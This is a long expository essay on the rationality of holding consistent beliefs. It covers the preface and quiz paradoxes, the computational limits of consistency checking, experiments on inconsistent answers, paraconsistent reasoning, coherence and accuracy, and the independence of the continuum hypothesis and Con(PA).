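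How hard she should look for the mistake depends on how much time and effort finding it would take. Smith recommends asking the quizmaster or looking things up, because trying to rank 100 answers by the strength of her evidence would be hopeless. Asking might take a few seconds. If she had to check the answers one by one in random order, she would need about fifty checks on average, and it might be sensible not to bother. A defender of Littlejohn's view can accept all of this, since it concerns whether further inquiry is worthwhile.

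The difference is clearest when inquiry is impossible. Suppose the quizmaster has left and Ruth has no way to check her answers. On Littlejohn's view, she can treat each answer as settled, because each is still very likely to be something she knows. Smith justified keeping them on the grounds that she needed time to find out which to give up. He says the length of this period depends on many things, including what else the person has to do, but that gives little guidance to someone who knows more time will not help. If Ruth may keep her answers indefinitely, her stopgap looks much like ordinary belief, but if she must eventually drop them, she gives up 99 true beliefs to get rid of one false one.

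## Consistency in minds that cannot check everything

Ruth knows from the quizmaster that one of her quiz answers is wrong. Most people with inconsistent beliefs have no one to tell them, so they would have to discover the conflict themselves. Once they have more than a few dozen beliefs, they may be unable to check whether the whole set is consistent.

### The size of the task

One way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is to list every possible combination of facts and look for one that would make all the beliefs true. When Ruth found the library dark, her beliefs concerned three yes-or-no questions, which allowed 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. In general, n sentences have 2ⁿ combinations if they are logically independent, meaning that the truth or falsity of some never settles whether another is true. Logicians call the full list a truth table and give each combination a row. The table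 below shows how long a computer would take to check every row at a million rows a second.

| Independent sentences | Rows in the truth table | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 millionths of a second |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A faster computer would not help much. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagines one that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the Big Bang, which he places 20 billion years ago, it would by now have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ of the roughly 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows in the table for 138 independent sentences. By his rough estimate, a person stores about 100,000 items of general knowledge and more than two million memories of particular events.

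Checking every row is slow, and better methods can often rule out many rows at once. But no known method is fast for every set of beliefs. The problem is harder when beliefs contain words such as "all" and "some". Cherniak points out that, by a theorem of Alonzo Church, no procedure can determine in every such case whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

Cherniak argues against the assumption that people are perfectly consistent apart from slips they can correct. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson built this assumption into their accounts of how to interpret other people's beliefs. Cherniak thinks a theory on which people have "God's brain" is at least incomplete. In an earlier paper, Cherniak (1983) replaces ideal rationality with minimal rationality, which demands less of people and takes account of how human memory works. If, as Harman's objection assumes, people are only obliged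 to do what they can, they have no duty to make all their beliefs consistent. At most, they have a duty to remove the conflicts they can find with reasonable effort.

Checking beliefs two at a time is much easier. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, consider someone who has 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Her 3,000 beliefs form 3,000 × 2,999 / 2 = 4,498,500 pairs. At one second a pair, she would need about 156 eight-hour days to check them all. Arkes and colleagues put it at over six years, but their own figures give the shorter time. Checking one new belief against the 3,000 she already has would take 50 minutes. But checking pairs would miss the conflict among the three beliefs about where Ann is, because every two of them are compatible. The same 3,000 beliefs form about 4.5 billion sets of three, which would take 142 years to check without a break,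 at one second a set.

A defender of consistency can reply that it remains the ideal even if nobody reaches it. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, doubts that even a perfect reasoner must be certain of every truth of logic. He imagines Dr Smart, a logician who never makes mistakes and has just proved a theorem. She then learns that someone has slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. Skipper thinks it would be dogmatic of her to remain certain of the theorem, since she has no independent reason to think the drug didn't affect her.

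His argument counts more against demanding certainty than against demanding consistency. If Dr Smart lowers her credence in the theorem, she breaks the rules of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1. But if she also stops believing the theorem, her full beliefs remain consistent, because removing a belief from a consistent set never makes it inconsistent.

### Catching people in an inconsistency

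It is hard to show that someone holds inconsistent beliefs at the same time. People who contradict what they said last week may have changed their minds, and others may only be guessing. Sommer and Lombrozo write in *Do Whales Have Hair?* that nobody had systematically demonstrated such inconsistency. They looked for people who gave inconsistent answers with no chance to learn anything in between, believed those answers, and acknowledged the conflict.

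In their first study, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three related questions. One set asked:

1. whether whales have hair;
2. whether they are mammals;
3. whether every mammal has hair.

Anyone who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" has given inconsistent answers. Some participants saw the questions in this order, while others saw them in reverse and so had just thought about mammals and hair when they reached the question about whales. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and Sommer and Lombrozo never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent. Afterwards, participants saw all three questions with their own answers and could say whether they wanted to change any.

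| | Helpful order (3, 2, 1) | Unhelpful order (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 8% | 20.5% |
| Gave answers that were consistent and all correct | 39% | 27% |
| Chose to revise an answer | 10.7% | 23% |

Of the 83 people who chose to revise, 69.9% picked an answer that caused an inconsistency, which Sommer and Lombrozo counted as revising towards consistency. People whose answers were inconsistent were also much more likely to revise than the others. Sommer and Lombrozo did not ask what the new answer would be, so some people counted as revising towards consistency might still have ended up with an inconsistent set.

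Inconsistent answers can also come from a misunderstanding. Someone might say that all ducks lay eggs, that male ducks don't, and that male ducks are ducks. She probably took the first question to be about species of duck, and noticed only later that it could be about individual birds. The second study therefore gave each of 274 adults one factual set, like the one about whales, and one ambiguous set, like the one about ducks, both in the unhelpful order.

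Participants gave inconsistent answers to 21.9% of the factual sets and 37.7% of the ambiguous ones. When they revised inconsistent answers, they nearly always moved towards consistency (97% of revisions for the factual sets and 92% for the ambiguous ones). Among those with inconsistent answers, 42% blamed the inconsistency on their own answers in the factual sets, but only 8% did so in the ambiguous sets, where 87% blamed it on how they had read the question.

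Even in the factual sets, 56% of people with inconsistent answers blamed their reading of the question. Only 8% of participants met the strictest test, which was to give inconsistent answers, choose to revise them and blame the answers themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo regard this as a conservative estimate of how many had inconsistent beliefs. But they designed the questions to elicit inconsistent answers, so neither this figure nor the 20.5% measures how often everyday beliefs conflict. Some participants may also have had no view about whales and hair until they read the question and pictured a smooth grey animal.

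The experiment supports the idea that people mostly notice conflicts between beliefs that come to mind together, and usually want to repair the conflicts they notice. It doesn't settle whether they ought to. Inconsistency can be common without being rational, just as frequent mistakes in arithmetic don't cast doubt on its rules. The wish to revise also doesn't prove that consistency matters for its own sake. Someone who sees her three answers side by side can work out that one is false, and she may simply want to get rid of the false one, as Kolodny would expect.

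Still, the choice of norm depends partly on how common inconsistency is. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, argues that if everyone turns out to be irrational by some standard, we need a standard that comes in degrees, and may have to ask whether the old one was too harsh. She also thinks many inconsistencies are best ignored. If she formed conflicting beliefs about welding during a lecture and never thought about welding again, sorting them out would waste effort.

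### Beliefs in compartments

Sommer and Lombrozo think inconsistency needs no special explanation, because nobody can compare all their beliefs and some will conflict until they happen to come to mind together. Other philosophers and psychologists explain inconsistency by fragmentation, the view that people store beliefs in separate compartments that guide different tasks. The beliefs in each compartment may be consistent with each other but conflict with those in another.

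Johnston retells a story about the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who was at a conference without her wallet. She borrowed money from a friend and then looked for her wallet to put it in. Johnston attributes this to a moment of forgetfulness. On the fragmentation view, the belief that she had forgotten her wallet guided her when she asked for a loan, but a different set of beliefs guided the familiar routine of putting money away.

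The whale questions are harder to explain this way. Sommer and Lombrozo point out that if compartments correspond to topics, all three beliefs should be in the same one. If every belief has its own compartment, then compartments no longer explain anything. A defender of fragmentation could say that the beliefs a person can draw on depend on the question she is trying to answer. This fits the way memory works, since someone who cannot recall an actor's name may recognise it when a friend suggests it. But as Sommer and Lombrozo note, most theories of fragmentation are not yet detailed enough to predict what people will say about whales.

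Fragmentation also offers a way to defend the author of the preface without giving up consistency. The defence assumes that the demand for consistency applies only to beliefs that form a single system, all of them available to guide whatever the person does. There are then two possibilities:

- The author's beliefs do not form a single system. The demand doesn't apply to them as a whole, so she has not violated it.
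- Her beliefs do form a single system. She then has every claim in the book in mind, along with her evidence for it, so she has no reason to believe that the book contains a mistake.

Either way, her rational beliefs never violate the demand. The second possibility seems right for a book with only two claims. An author who clearly remembered both claims and her evidence for them would be silly to add that one of the claims was false.

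But the length of the book explains this better than the author's memory does. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, as before, a book with two claims has about a 2% chance of containing a mistake, and a book with 300 has a 95% chance. Remembering all her evidence would not change these figures, because it would still leave each claim with a 1% chance of being false. The author can add up these risks and still believe every claim. This answers a defender who objects that worrying about such small chances leads to scepticism, as it would if she had to give up each claim that could be false.

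The first possibility is no more secure, because an author can bring all her claims together. She can print them in a numbered list below the preface and read it all through. She may be unable to think about 300 claims in detail at once, but she can think of them as "the claims on this list", and she knows that they are not all true if the preface is right. In the quiz, all of Ruth's answers are on a single sheet, and the quizmaster's remark is about that sheet. Fragmentation helps to explain why people miss conflicts, so it is little excuse for someone who has noticed one.

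### Why a contradiction does not make people believe everything

In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, a property known as explosion. Suppose Ruth believes that the library closes at six, because of an old leaflet, and also that it doesn't, because of what a librarian said. She could then reason as follows:

1. The library closes at six.
2. So the library closes at six or the moon is made of cheese.
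3. But the library does not close at six, so the moon is made of cheese.

Line 2 follows from line 1 because an "or" sentence is true if either part is. Line 3 rules out one part of line 2, so the other must be true. Any sentence could replace the one about the moon.

Nobody reasons like this in practice, and Ruth can still draw sensible conclusions about other subjects. A theory of reasoning from inconsistent beliefs should explain which conclusions are sensible. Suppose she also believes that the atlas is on the first floor or in the basement, and that it is not on the first floor. She wants to conclude that it is in the basement.

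Rescher and Manor proposed that people in this position reason from maximal consistent subsets. Each is a consistent set of the person's beliefs that would become inconsistent if any of their other beliefs were added. Ruth's four beliefs have two such subsets. Both contain her beliefs about the atlas, but one adds that the library closes at six and the other that it does not. On the cautious version of the proposal, she may conclude only what follows from both subsets. She can therefore conclude that the atlas is in the basement, but she can no longer conclude anything about whether the library closes at six.

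The other remedy is a paraconsistent logic, which is any logic without explosion. In Priest's version, a sentence can be true, false or both. A sentence that is both counts as true, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. Suppose "the library closes at six" is both true and false, and "the moon is made of cheese" is only false. Then lines 1 and 2 are true, and so is "the library does not close at six", but the conclusion about the moon is only false, so the step to line 3 is invalid.

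| Conclusion | Classical logic | Maximal consistent subsets | Priest's logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes at six | Yes | No | Yes |
| The library does not close at six | Yes | No | Yes |
| The atlas is in the basement | Yes | Yes | No |
| The moon is made of cheese | Yes | No | No |

Priest's logic lets Ruth keep both beliefs about the library, but she can no longer work out where the atlas is. To do that, she would have to rule out one part of an "or" sentence and conclude that the other is true, as in the step to line 3. That inference would fail if "the atlas is on the first floor" were both true and false. Some paraconsistent logicians restore such inferences by assuming that no sentence is both true and false unless the premises force it to be. Ruth could then conclude that the atlas is in the basement, because only her beliefs about the library conflict.

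The main drawback of using maximal consistent subsets is that Ruth gives up the librarian's information as well as the leaflet's. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, extends Rescher's work by ranking premises by reliability. In daylight, for example, people should trust their eyes more than their ears about where an object is. In Roos's method, Ruth starts with her most reliable belief and works down the ranking, adding each belief that is consistent with those already added. If she trusts the librarian more than the leaflet, she will conclude that the library does not close at six. If the ranking doesn't say which of two beliefs is more reliable, she must consider every way of completing it and accept only the conclusions that follow in every case.

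The results also depend on how Ruth divides up her beliefs. Suppose the leaflet gave her a single belief, that the library closes at six and the atlas is not on the first floor. The subset without this belief would no longer imply that the atlas is in the basement, so she would lose that conclusion. To find the maximal consistent subsets, she would also have to do the consistency checks that are infeasible for large sets.

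Neither remedy works well for the quiz. Together, Ruth's 100 answers and the quizmaster's report have 101 maximal consistent subsets. One contains all the answers but not the report. Each of the others contains the report and 99 answers, so it implies that the missing answer is wrong. No answer follows from all 101 subsets, and Ruth can conclude only that at most one answer is wrong. Johnston argues that it is sometimes better to draw on an inconsistent set of beliefs than on a consistent part of it, and the quiz seems to be such a case.

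Priest's logic lets Ruth keep all her answers and the report, but it also lets her combine them and infer both that all 100 answers are right and that not all of them are. Someone who holds the threshold view avoids this contradiction by rejecting closure under conjunction.

### Whether consistent people are more accurate

If people cannot be fully consistent, it would be useful to know whether those who are more consistent also have more accurate beliefs. Most of the evidence concerns credences. Psychologists call credences coherent if they obey the rules of probability, so Ruth's credences would be incoherent if she had a credence of 0.7 that the library closes at six and 0.5 that it does not.

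A mathematical result suggests that coherence and accuracy are linked. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, cite a proof that, on reasonable measures of accuracy, every incoherent set of estimates has a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever happens. For Ruth, one such alternative is 0.6 and 0.4. A common measure of error adds up the squared differences between each credence and the proposition's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

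| Ruth's credences | Error if the library closes at six | Error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

This compares Ruth with a more coherent version of herself, so it does not follow that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones. In an example from Arkes and colleagues, a person who gives a probability of 99% to HIV not causing AIDS, and 1% to HIV causing it, is coherent. Someone who gives 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS, and 1% to HIV not causing it, is incoherent but much closer to the truth. The South African government once held a view like the first person's, and by one estimate its failure to provide timely treatment led to 330,000 deaths.

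Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested whether people with more consistent beliefs also have more accurate ones. They interviewed 133 men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, 123 of them economists, about prostate cancer and the PSA blood test used to screen for it. The interviewer told them that, among men in their fifties without symptoms, about 5% test positive and 2.5% have the cancer, then asked for the probability that a man who tests positive has cancer and the probability that a man with cancer tests positive.

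The correct answers depend on medical facts, but their ratio follows from the 5% and 2.5% figures alone. Multiplying the first probability by 5% gives the share of men who both have cancer and test positive, and multiplying the second by 2.5% gives the same share. The first probability must therefore be half the second, so answers of 30% and 60% would be coherent even if both were wrong. Berg and colleagues measured incoherence by how far each man's ratio was from one half, and accuracy by two other questions, about an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it.

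Incoherence and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.042). The 24 men whose answers were perfectly coherent were, if anything, less accurate than the rest, with an average error score of 1.26 against 0.90. The two least accurate men in the sample were both perfectly coherent. Incoherence also did not predict who had taken a PSA test, although a doctor's influence did.

The study had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third, but it could easily have missed a weaker one. It also measured each man's coherence from a single pair of answers. The accuracy test mostly measured whether he knew two medical statistics, and however carefully he reasoned, he could not have worked out how many men die of prostate cancer.

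Zhu and colleagues chose a task where reasoning and experience could help. They asked 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how often certain combinations of three cards would come up in 1,000 deals. Some sets of questions covered every possible outcome without overlap, such as the cards having one, two or three suits, so coherent answers had to add up to 1,000. Participants also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls.

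Perfectly accurate answers are always coherent, so measuring accuracy and coherence from the same answers would have automatically produced a correlation. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared each person's coherence on one group of questions with their accuracy on another, which gave 30 correlations for each level of experience. Of each 30, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts. None was significantly negative.

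They explain the link by supposing that people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of cases. Someone who recalls a larger sample will tend to be both more accurate and more coherent. In their model, the strength of the link depends on the probabilities involved, and in some earlier experiments it would have been too weak to detect. If so, accuracy and coherence go together because both depend on the size of the sample, and making someone's estimates coherent may improve their accuracy less than giving her more experience to draw on.

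Coherence can also help someone decide whom to trust. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed experiments in which people gave probabilities for related claims, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two. The researchers found that giving more weight to a group's more coherent members could make its average answer more accurate. But the heaviest weighting sometimes made the average worse, and a person's coherence on one task only weakly predicted their accuracy on another.

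They suggest two reasons why the method works. In some tasks, such as combining statistics, people need to follow the rules of probability to get the right answer. In others, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will easily give coherent answers of 100%, 0% and 100%, but someone who is guessing may not. Similarly, Kolodny treats contradictory full beliefs as a sign of missing evidence.

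There is little evidence that incoherence does people much practical harm. Economists have long warned that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay for one swap after another until she had no money left. Arkes and colleagues reviewed 107 articles on the subject and found no case of this happening to a real person. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate, and received ten suggestions, only one of which deserved a closer look. They accept that incoherence may still do harm, since hardly anyone had looked for it. Much of the research they reviewed concerned preferences, which can conflict without involving any false belief.

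## Questions that the accepted axioms leave open

A reasoner with unlimited time and memory could eventually find any contradiction that followed from her beliefs, but her beliefs would still leave some questions unanswered. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where people state their assumptions as axioms and can sometimes prove that the axioms leave a question open.

### The continuum hypothesis

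Two sets have the same size if their members can pair off with none left over. By this standard there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, since 0 pairs with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on. In 1874, the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the whole numbers cannot pair off with the real numbers, the numbers that infinite decimals represent. His later, simpler argument starts with any list of infinite decimals, one for each whole number. Cantor builds a new decimal out of 4s and 5s so that its first digit differs from the first digit of the first decimal, its second digit from the second digit of the second, and so on. The new decimal differs from every decimal on the list, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore more real numbers than whole numbers, although both sets are infinite.

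The continuum hypothesis is the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is either the same size as the set of whole numbers or the same size as the set of all real numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, Cantor tried and failed to prove it. David Hilbert, who put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century, also tried and failed.

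Mathematicians write ℵ₀ for the size of the set of whole numbers, ℵ₁ for the next infinite size, ℵ₂ for the one after that, and so on. A set with n members has 2ⁿ subsets, so they write 2^ℵ₀ for the number of sets of whole numbers, which is also the number of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is the equation 2^ℵ₀ = ℵ₁.

The standard axioms for sets are called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. They state which sets exist. One axiom, for example, is that every set has a set of all its subsets. Nearly all ordinary mathematics follows from ZFC, but two theorems explain why nobody could settle the continuum hypothesis with it:

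- Kurt Gödel (1938): if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds the continuum hypothesis.
- Paul Cohen (1963): if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when one adds the negation of the continuum hypothesis.

Gödel showed that any universe of sets that satisfies the axioms contains a smaller one, made up only of sets that can be built in stages from explicit definitions. ZFC and the continuum hypothesis are both true in this smaller universe, so if the two together led to a contradiction, ZFC alone would already lead to one. Cohen instead extended a universe by adding new sets, a method called forcing, much as mathematicians extended the real numbers by adding a square root of −1. He added so many new real numbers that the continuum hypothesis became false.

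Suppose Ruth takes up set theory and accepts ZFC. ZFC does not settle the continuum hypothesis, so the hypothesis is like the question of whether the library owns the atlas. A norm of consistency forbids her to add both the hypothesis and its negation, but does not help her choose between them. She has more than two options, because if the hypothesis is false, ZFC still allows 2^ℵ₀ to be ℵ₂, ℵ₁₇ or many other sizes.

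### Why consistency is not enough

Arithmetic seems to be a counterexample to some philosophers' view that all consistent axioms are equally good. *Truth in Mathematics* (Koellner 2022) traces this view to Hans Reichenbach, who thought axioms were arbitrary definitions and so neither true nor false, and to Rudolf Carnap, who held that any consistent set of postulates was legitimate.

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. It contains basic facts about addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Gödel showed how to assign a code number to every sentence and every proof, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. The sentence Con(PA), short for "PA is consistent", states that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA.

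Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "PA does not prove G". This resembles the liar sentence, with "provable" in place of "true". If PA proved G, one could check that proof within PA, so PA would prove "PA proves G", which contradicts G. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. One can carry out this argument within PA, so PA proves "if Con(PA), then G". If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

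It follows that someone can add the claim that PA is inconsistent to PA without creating a contradiction, provided there was none before:

1. Suppose PA together with not-Con(PA) led to a contradiction.
2. That would refute not-Con(PA), so PA would prove Con(PA).
3. By Gödel's theorem, PA proves Con(PA) only if PA is inconsistent.
4. So if PA is consistent, PA together with not-Con(PA) is consistent too.

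Ruth should still reject this theory if she trusts PA. Trusting PA means taking its axioms to be true, and anything that follows from true axioms is also true. Since 0 = 1 is false, nobody can prove it from the axioms, so PA is consistent. Koellner points out that the independence of Con(PA) also shows that it is true. A calculation can check whether any given number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If some number did, PA would prove that it did, and Con(PA) would not be independent. This argument doesn't work for the continuum hypothesis, because a counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers, which no calculation could check.

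The rejected theory is consistent in the logician's sense, meaning that no contradiction follows from it. It implies that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, but also that 0 does not, that 1 does not, and so on for each whole number. With a finite list of candidates, these claims would lead to a contradiction, as they did in the search for Ann. But a proof has only finitely many steps, so it cannot use all of the infinitely many denials. Because the theory is consistent, its sentences are all true on some interpretation, perhaps one where "number" also covers strange objects that come after all the ordinary numbers. If Ruth means the ordinary whole numbers, the sentences cannot all be true, but she can know this only if she knows that PA is consistent.

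Cheng (2026), in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, gives further grounds for preferring PA with Con(PA). The rival theory proves its own inconsistency. It also adds no strength, in the sense that it can be translated into PA so that every theorem remains a theorem, whereas PA with Con(PA) cannot. Cheng adds that adopting Con(PA) is the natural first step in a series of stronger theories, and that anyone who accepts PA is arguably committed to its consistency anyway. The last ground is closest to Ruth's own reason. The others show that PA with Con(PA) is more useful, but they would not persuade someone who doubted that it was true.

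### One universe of sets or many

Ruth's reason for believing Con(PA) assumes that there is a fact about the whole numbers for her to get right. Whether there is such a fact about the continuum hypothesis is more controversial. In *The Set-Theoretic Multiverse*, Hamkins (2011) uses "the universe view" for the position that there is a single universe of all sets, in which every question about sets has a definite answer. On this view, the independence of the continuum hypothesis shows only that the axioms are too weak to settle it. Gödel held a view of this kind. If he was right, a mathematician who accepts the continuum hypothesis and one who rejects it have contradictory beliefs, and exactly one of them is right.

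Hamkins defends the multiverse view instead. He thinks there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that these universes are as real as the universe view takes its single universe to be. The continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. He regards the question as settled, because set theorists know in great detail how the hypothesis behaves across the multiverse. In *Is the Dream Solution of the Continuum Hypothesis Attainable?* (2012), he compares the hypothesis to a light switch, because forcing can extend any universe to one where it is true and to another where it is false.

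On this view, the two sides need not conflict, because the continuum hypothesis can be true in one universe and false in another. Ruth can believe both claims, but she still cannot believe that the hypothesis is both true and false in the same universe. The multiverse view also allows her to prefer some universes to others.

Hamkins's main argument is that set theorists have spent decades constructing and exploring these universes, which seem to them good places to do mathematics. A supporter of the universe view has to explain this experience differently, perhaps by saying that set theorists are studying imitations of other universes inside the one real universe. Hamkins accepts that some of these imitations come "maddeningly close" to what they imitate, although none is a complete copy. His argument may also prove too much, since logicians can study structures that satisfy PA and not-Con(PA)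 as well, but most people would not conclude that the consistency of PA depends on which numbers one has in mind.

Others think that the axioms describe no universe at all. According to *Formalism 25* (Katz, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025), the logician Abraham Robinson thought that mathematicians should carry on as if infinite collections existed, but that their theories had no intended structure to describe. He therefore did not assume that every mathematical question has a definite answer.

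### Conflicting arithmetics

Picollo and Waxman (2024), in *Arithmetical pluralism and the objectivity of syntax*, take seriously the idea that arithmetic has no single correct version either. They compare arithmetic to geometry. Someone who uses Euclid's geometry says that parallel lines never meet, while someone who uses another geometry may sincerely say that they sometimes do. Many philosophers think that both speak truly, because "point" and "line" have different meanings in the two geometries. Similarly, one community might accept PA with Con(PA) and another PA with not-Con(PA), each speaking truly in its own language. One motivation for this view is that people cannot point to numbers, so number words can get their meaning only from how people use them. If that use amounts to accepting a theory like PA, nothing seems to determine the truth of sentences that PA leaves open.

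Picollo and Waxman say that PA with Con(PA) and PA with not-Con(PA) are both consistent if PA is. Cheng corrects them, because the consistency of PA guarantees only that PA with not-Con(PA) is consistent. For PA with Con(PA), one must also assume that, for any property that calculation can check, PA never proves that some number has it while also proving of each particular number that it doesn't. Anyone who thinks that PA is true of the ordinary numbers will accept this assumption.

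Koellner and Hilary Putnam object that whether PA is consistent is a matter of fact, so one of the two communities must be wrong. Jared Warren replies that this objection depends on translating the second community's sentences word for word. Its speakers, whom he imagines as Martians, may use "numbers" to include some objects that are not ordinary numbers and code no real proof. If so, they are not saying that PA is inconsistent when they assert "not-Con(PA)", just as someone using another geometry is not contradicting Euclid.

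Picollo and Waxman think this reply fails, because the Martians must also be able to talk about proofs directly:

1. A proof is a string of symbols, and the Martians need to apply arithmetic to strings, for example to count the symbols in one.
2. They can therefore reason about strings and numbers in one language, and use induction on both.
3. They can then prove that strings and numbers match one to one in a way that preserves their structure, so each claim about numbers is equivalent to a corresponding claim about strings.
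4. Since they accept that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, they must also accept that some string is a proof of 0 = 1.

The Martians must therefore say that PA is inconsistent in their own sense of "proof". Picollo and Waxman conclude that anyone who believes in many arithmetics must also believe in many theories of proof and consistency, and they regard this combination as coherent.

As long as the two communities keep to their own languages, they do not contradict each other. But if Ruth used both kinds of number word and applied induction to everything she could say, she could prove that the two kinds of number had the same structure. She could not then consistently accept Con(PA) for one kind and reject it for the other.

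This makes pluralism about arithmetic harder to accept for anyone who cares about consistency. On this view, two communities could examine the same axioms, reach opposite verdicts on whether the axioms were consistent, and both be right. They would still agree about every proof that anyone could write down, since the Martian theory also refutes each particular candidate proof of 0 = 1. But if no string that anyone could check is a proof of 0 = 1, it is hard to see why the Martians' extra "proofs" should count as proofs.

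Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, avoids this drawback with a middle position, on which there is only one true arithmetic but many equally real versions of other mathematical structures. A person could then treat the consistency of PA as a plain fact while denying that the continuum hypothesis has a single answer.

### What could favour an axiom

Gödel thought mathematicians should look for new axioms to settle questions ZFC leaves open. His main candidates were large cardinal axioms, which state that some infinite sets are so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. An axiom can have intrinsic support, when it seems to follow from the idea of a set, or extrinsic support, when it has fruitful consequences.

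Koellner compares extrinsic support to evidence in physics. In mathematics, calculations take the place of observations. For example, someone can check that a particular string is not a proof of a contradiction, and then generalise that no string is. When two theories agree on all such generalisations, mathematicians need theoretical reasons to choose between them. Physicists were in a similar position with Albert Einstein's and Hendrik Lorentz's theories of space and time, which made the same predictions, and they had good theoretical reasons to prefer Einstein's.

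His best example concerns infinite games. In Müller (2024), *Independence Phenomena in Mathematics*, two players take turns naming whole numbers for ever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set that they agreed on beforehand. The set is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. ZFC proves that fairly simple sets are determined. The claim that every set is determined contradicts the axiom of choice, but one can consistently restrict it to a large class of sets that are definable in a broad sense, if certain large cardinal axioms are consistent. Koellner gives several reasons to accept this restricted axiom:

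- It has plausible consequences. For example, nobody could use definable pieces for the notorious construction that takes a ball apart and reassembles it as two balls of the same size.
- A group of its plausible consequences implies the axiom in return, so no rival theory can have all of them without it. Physicists can never rule out rivals in this way.
- Large cardinal axioms also imply it, although they come from a different part of set theory.
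- Even some strong theories that contradict each other both imply it.

Koellner admits that judgements of plausibility are less secure than observations. But the last two reasons do not depend much on anyone's sense of what is plausible, and they make it hard to see the axiom as an arbitrary choice. They also show how conflicting theories can provide evidence. At most one of two incompatible theories is true, but if both imply the axiom, someone undecided between them has a reason to accept it.

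Large cardinals did not settle the continuum hypothesis, which Gödel had chosen as a test case. Cohen's method can change whether the hypothesis is true without disturbing the large cardinals in a universe, so adding them to the axioms leaves it independent. Müller compares the results of three kinds of axiom:

| Axiom | Is there a size between the whole numbers and the real numbers? |
|---|---|
| Every set is determined (without the axiom of choice) | No |
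| Large cardinal axioms | Still undecided |
| The Proper Forcing Axiom, which guarantees that certain sets used in forcing exist | Yes, exactly one |

All three kinds of axiom are fruitful, so fruitfulness alone does not settle the matter.

### Whether a new axiom could still succeed

Hamkins thinks that no new axiom can now settle the continuum hypothesis by seeming obviously true. He argues that set theorists know universes where the hypothesis holds and universes where it fails so well that they would reject any principle that ruled out either kind. He compares such a principle to telling people who have been to Manhattan that only Brooklyn exists.

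His test case is an argument by Chris Freiling that the hypothesis is false. If it is true, one can arrange the real numbers in an order where each has no more predecessors than there are whole numbers. Now throw two darts at a line, and suppose that they land at x and y:

1. The predecessors of x make up a negligible part of the line, so the second dart almost certainly misses them. That means that y comes after x in the order.
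2. The order of the throws should not matter, so by the same reasoning x almost certainly comes after y.
3. They cannot both come after each other, so no such order exists and the continuum hypothesis is false.

Hamkins reports that many mathematicians find the principle behind Freiling's dart argument appealing until they learn that it refutes the continuum hypothesis. More experienced mathematicians object that Freiling assigns probabilities to sets too badly behaved to have them. Hamkins takes this as support for his prediction that set theorists will reject any such principle. But the objection draws on experience with badly behaved sets, not with universes where the continuum hypothesis is true, so it only partly supports the prediction. The prediction also concerns what set theorists will accept, and a believer in a single universe could reply that they might all resist a true axiom.

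### Koellner's tiers

Koellner does not give one answer for the whole of mathematics. His position depends on what a question is about:

- Whole numbers: he sees no convincing case for pluralism, because our conception of the whole numbers is so clear.
- Sets of whole numbers: he thinks there are strong theoretical reasons for accepting some axioms and rejecting others, as in the case of infinite games.
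- Sets of real numbers, which include the subject of the continuum hypothesis: he leaves open whether there is a single right answer.

Koellner denies that independence alone establishes pluralism, even at the third level. Con(PA) is independent of PA, but accepting it is not a matter of convenience. A critic might reply that Con(PA) differs from the continuum hypothesis because the independence of Con(PA) settles whether it is true. But the independence of some more complicated sentences about whole numbers does not settle whether they are true, and Koellner thinks the choice between accepting and rejecting them is still not arbitrary.

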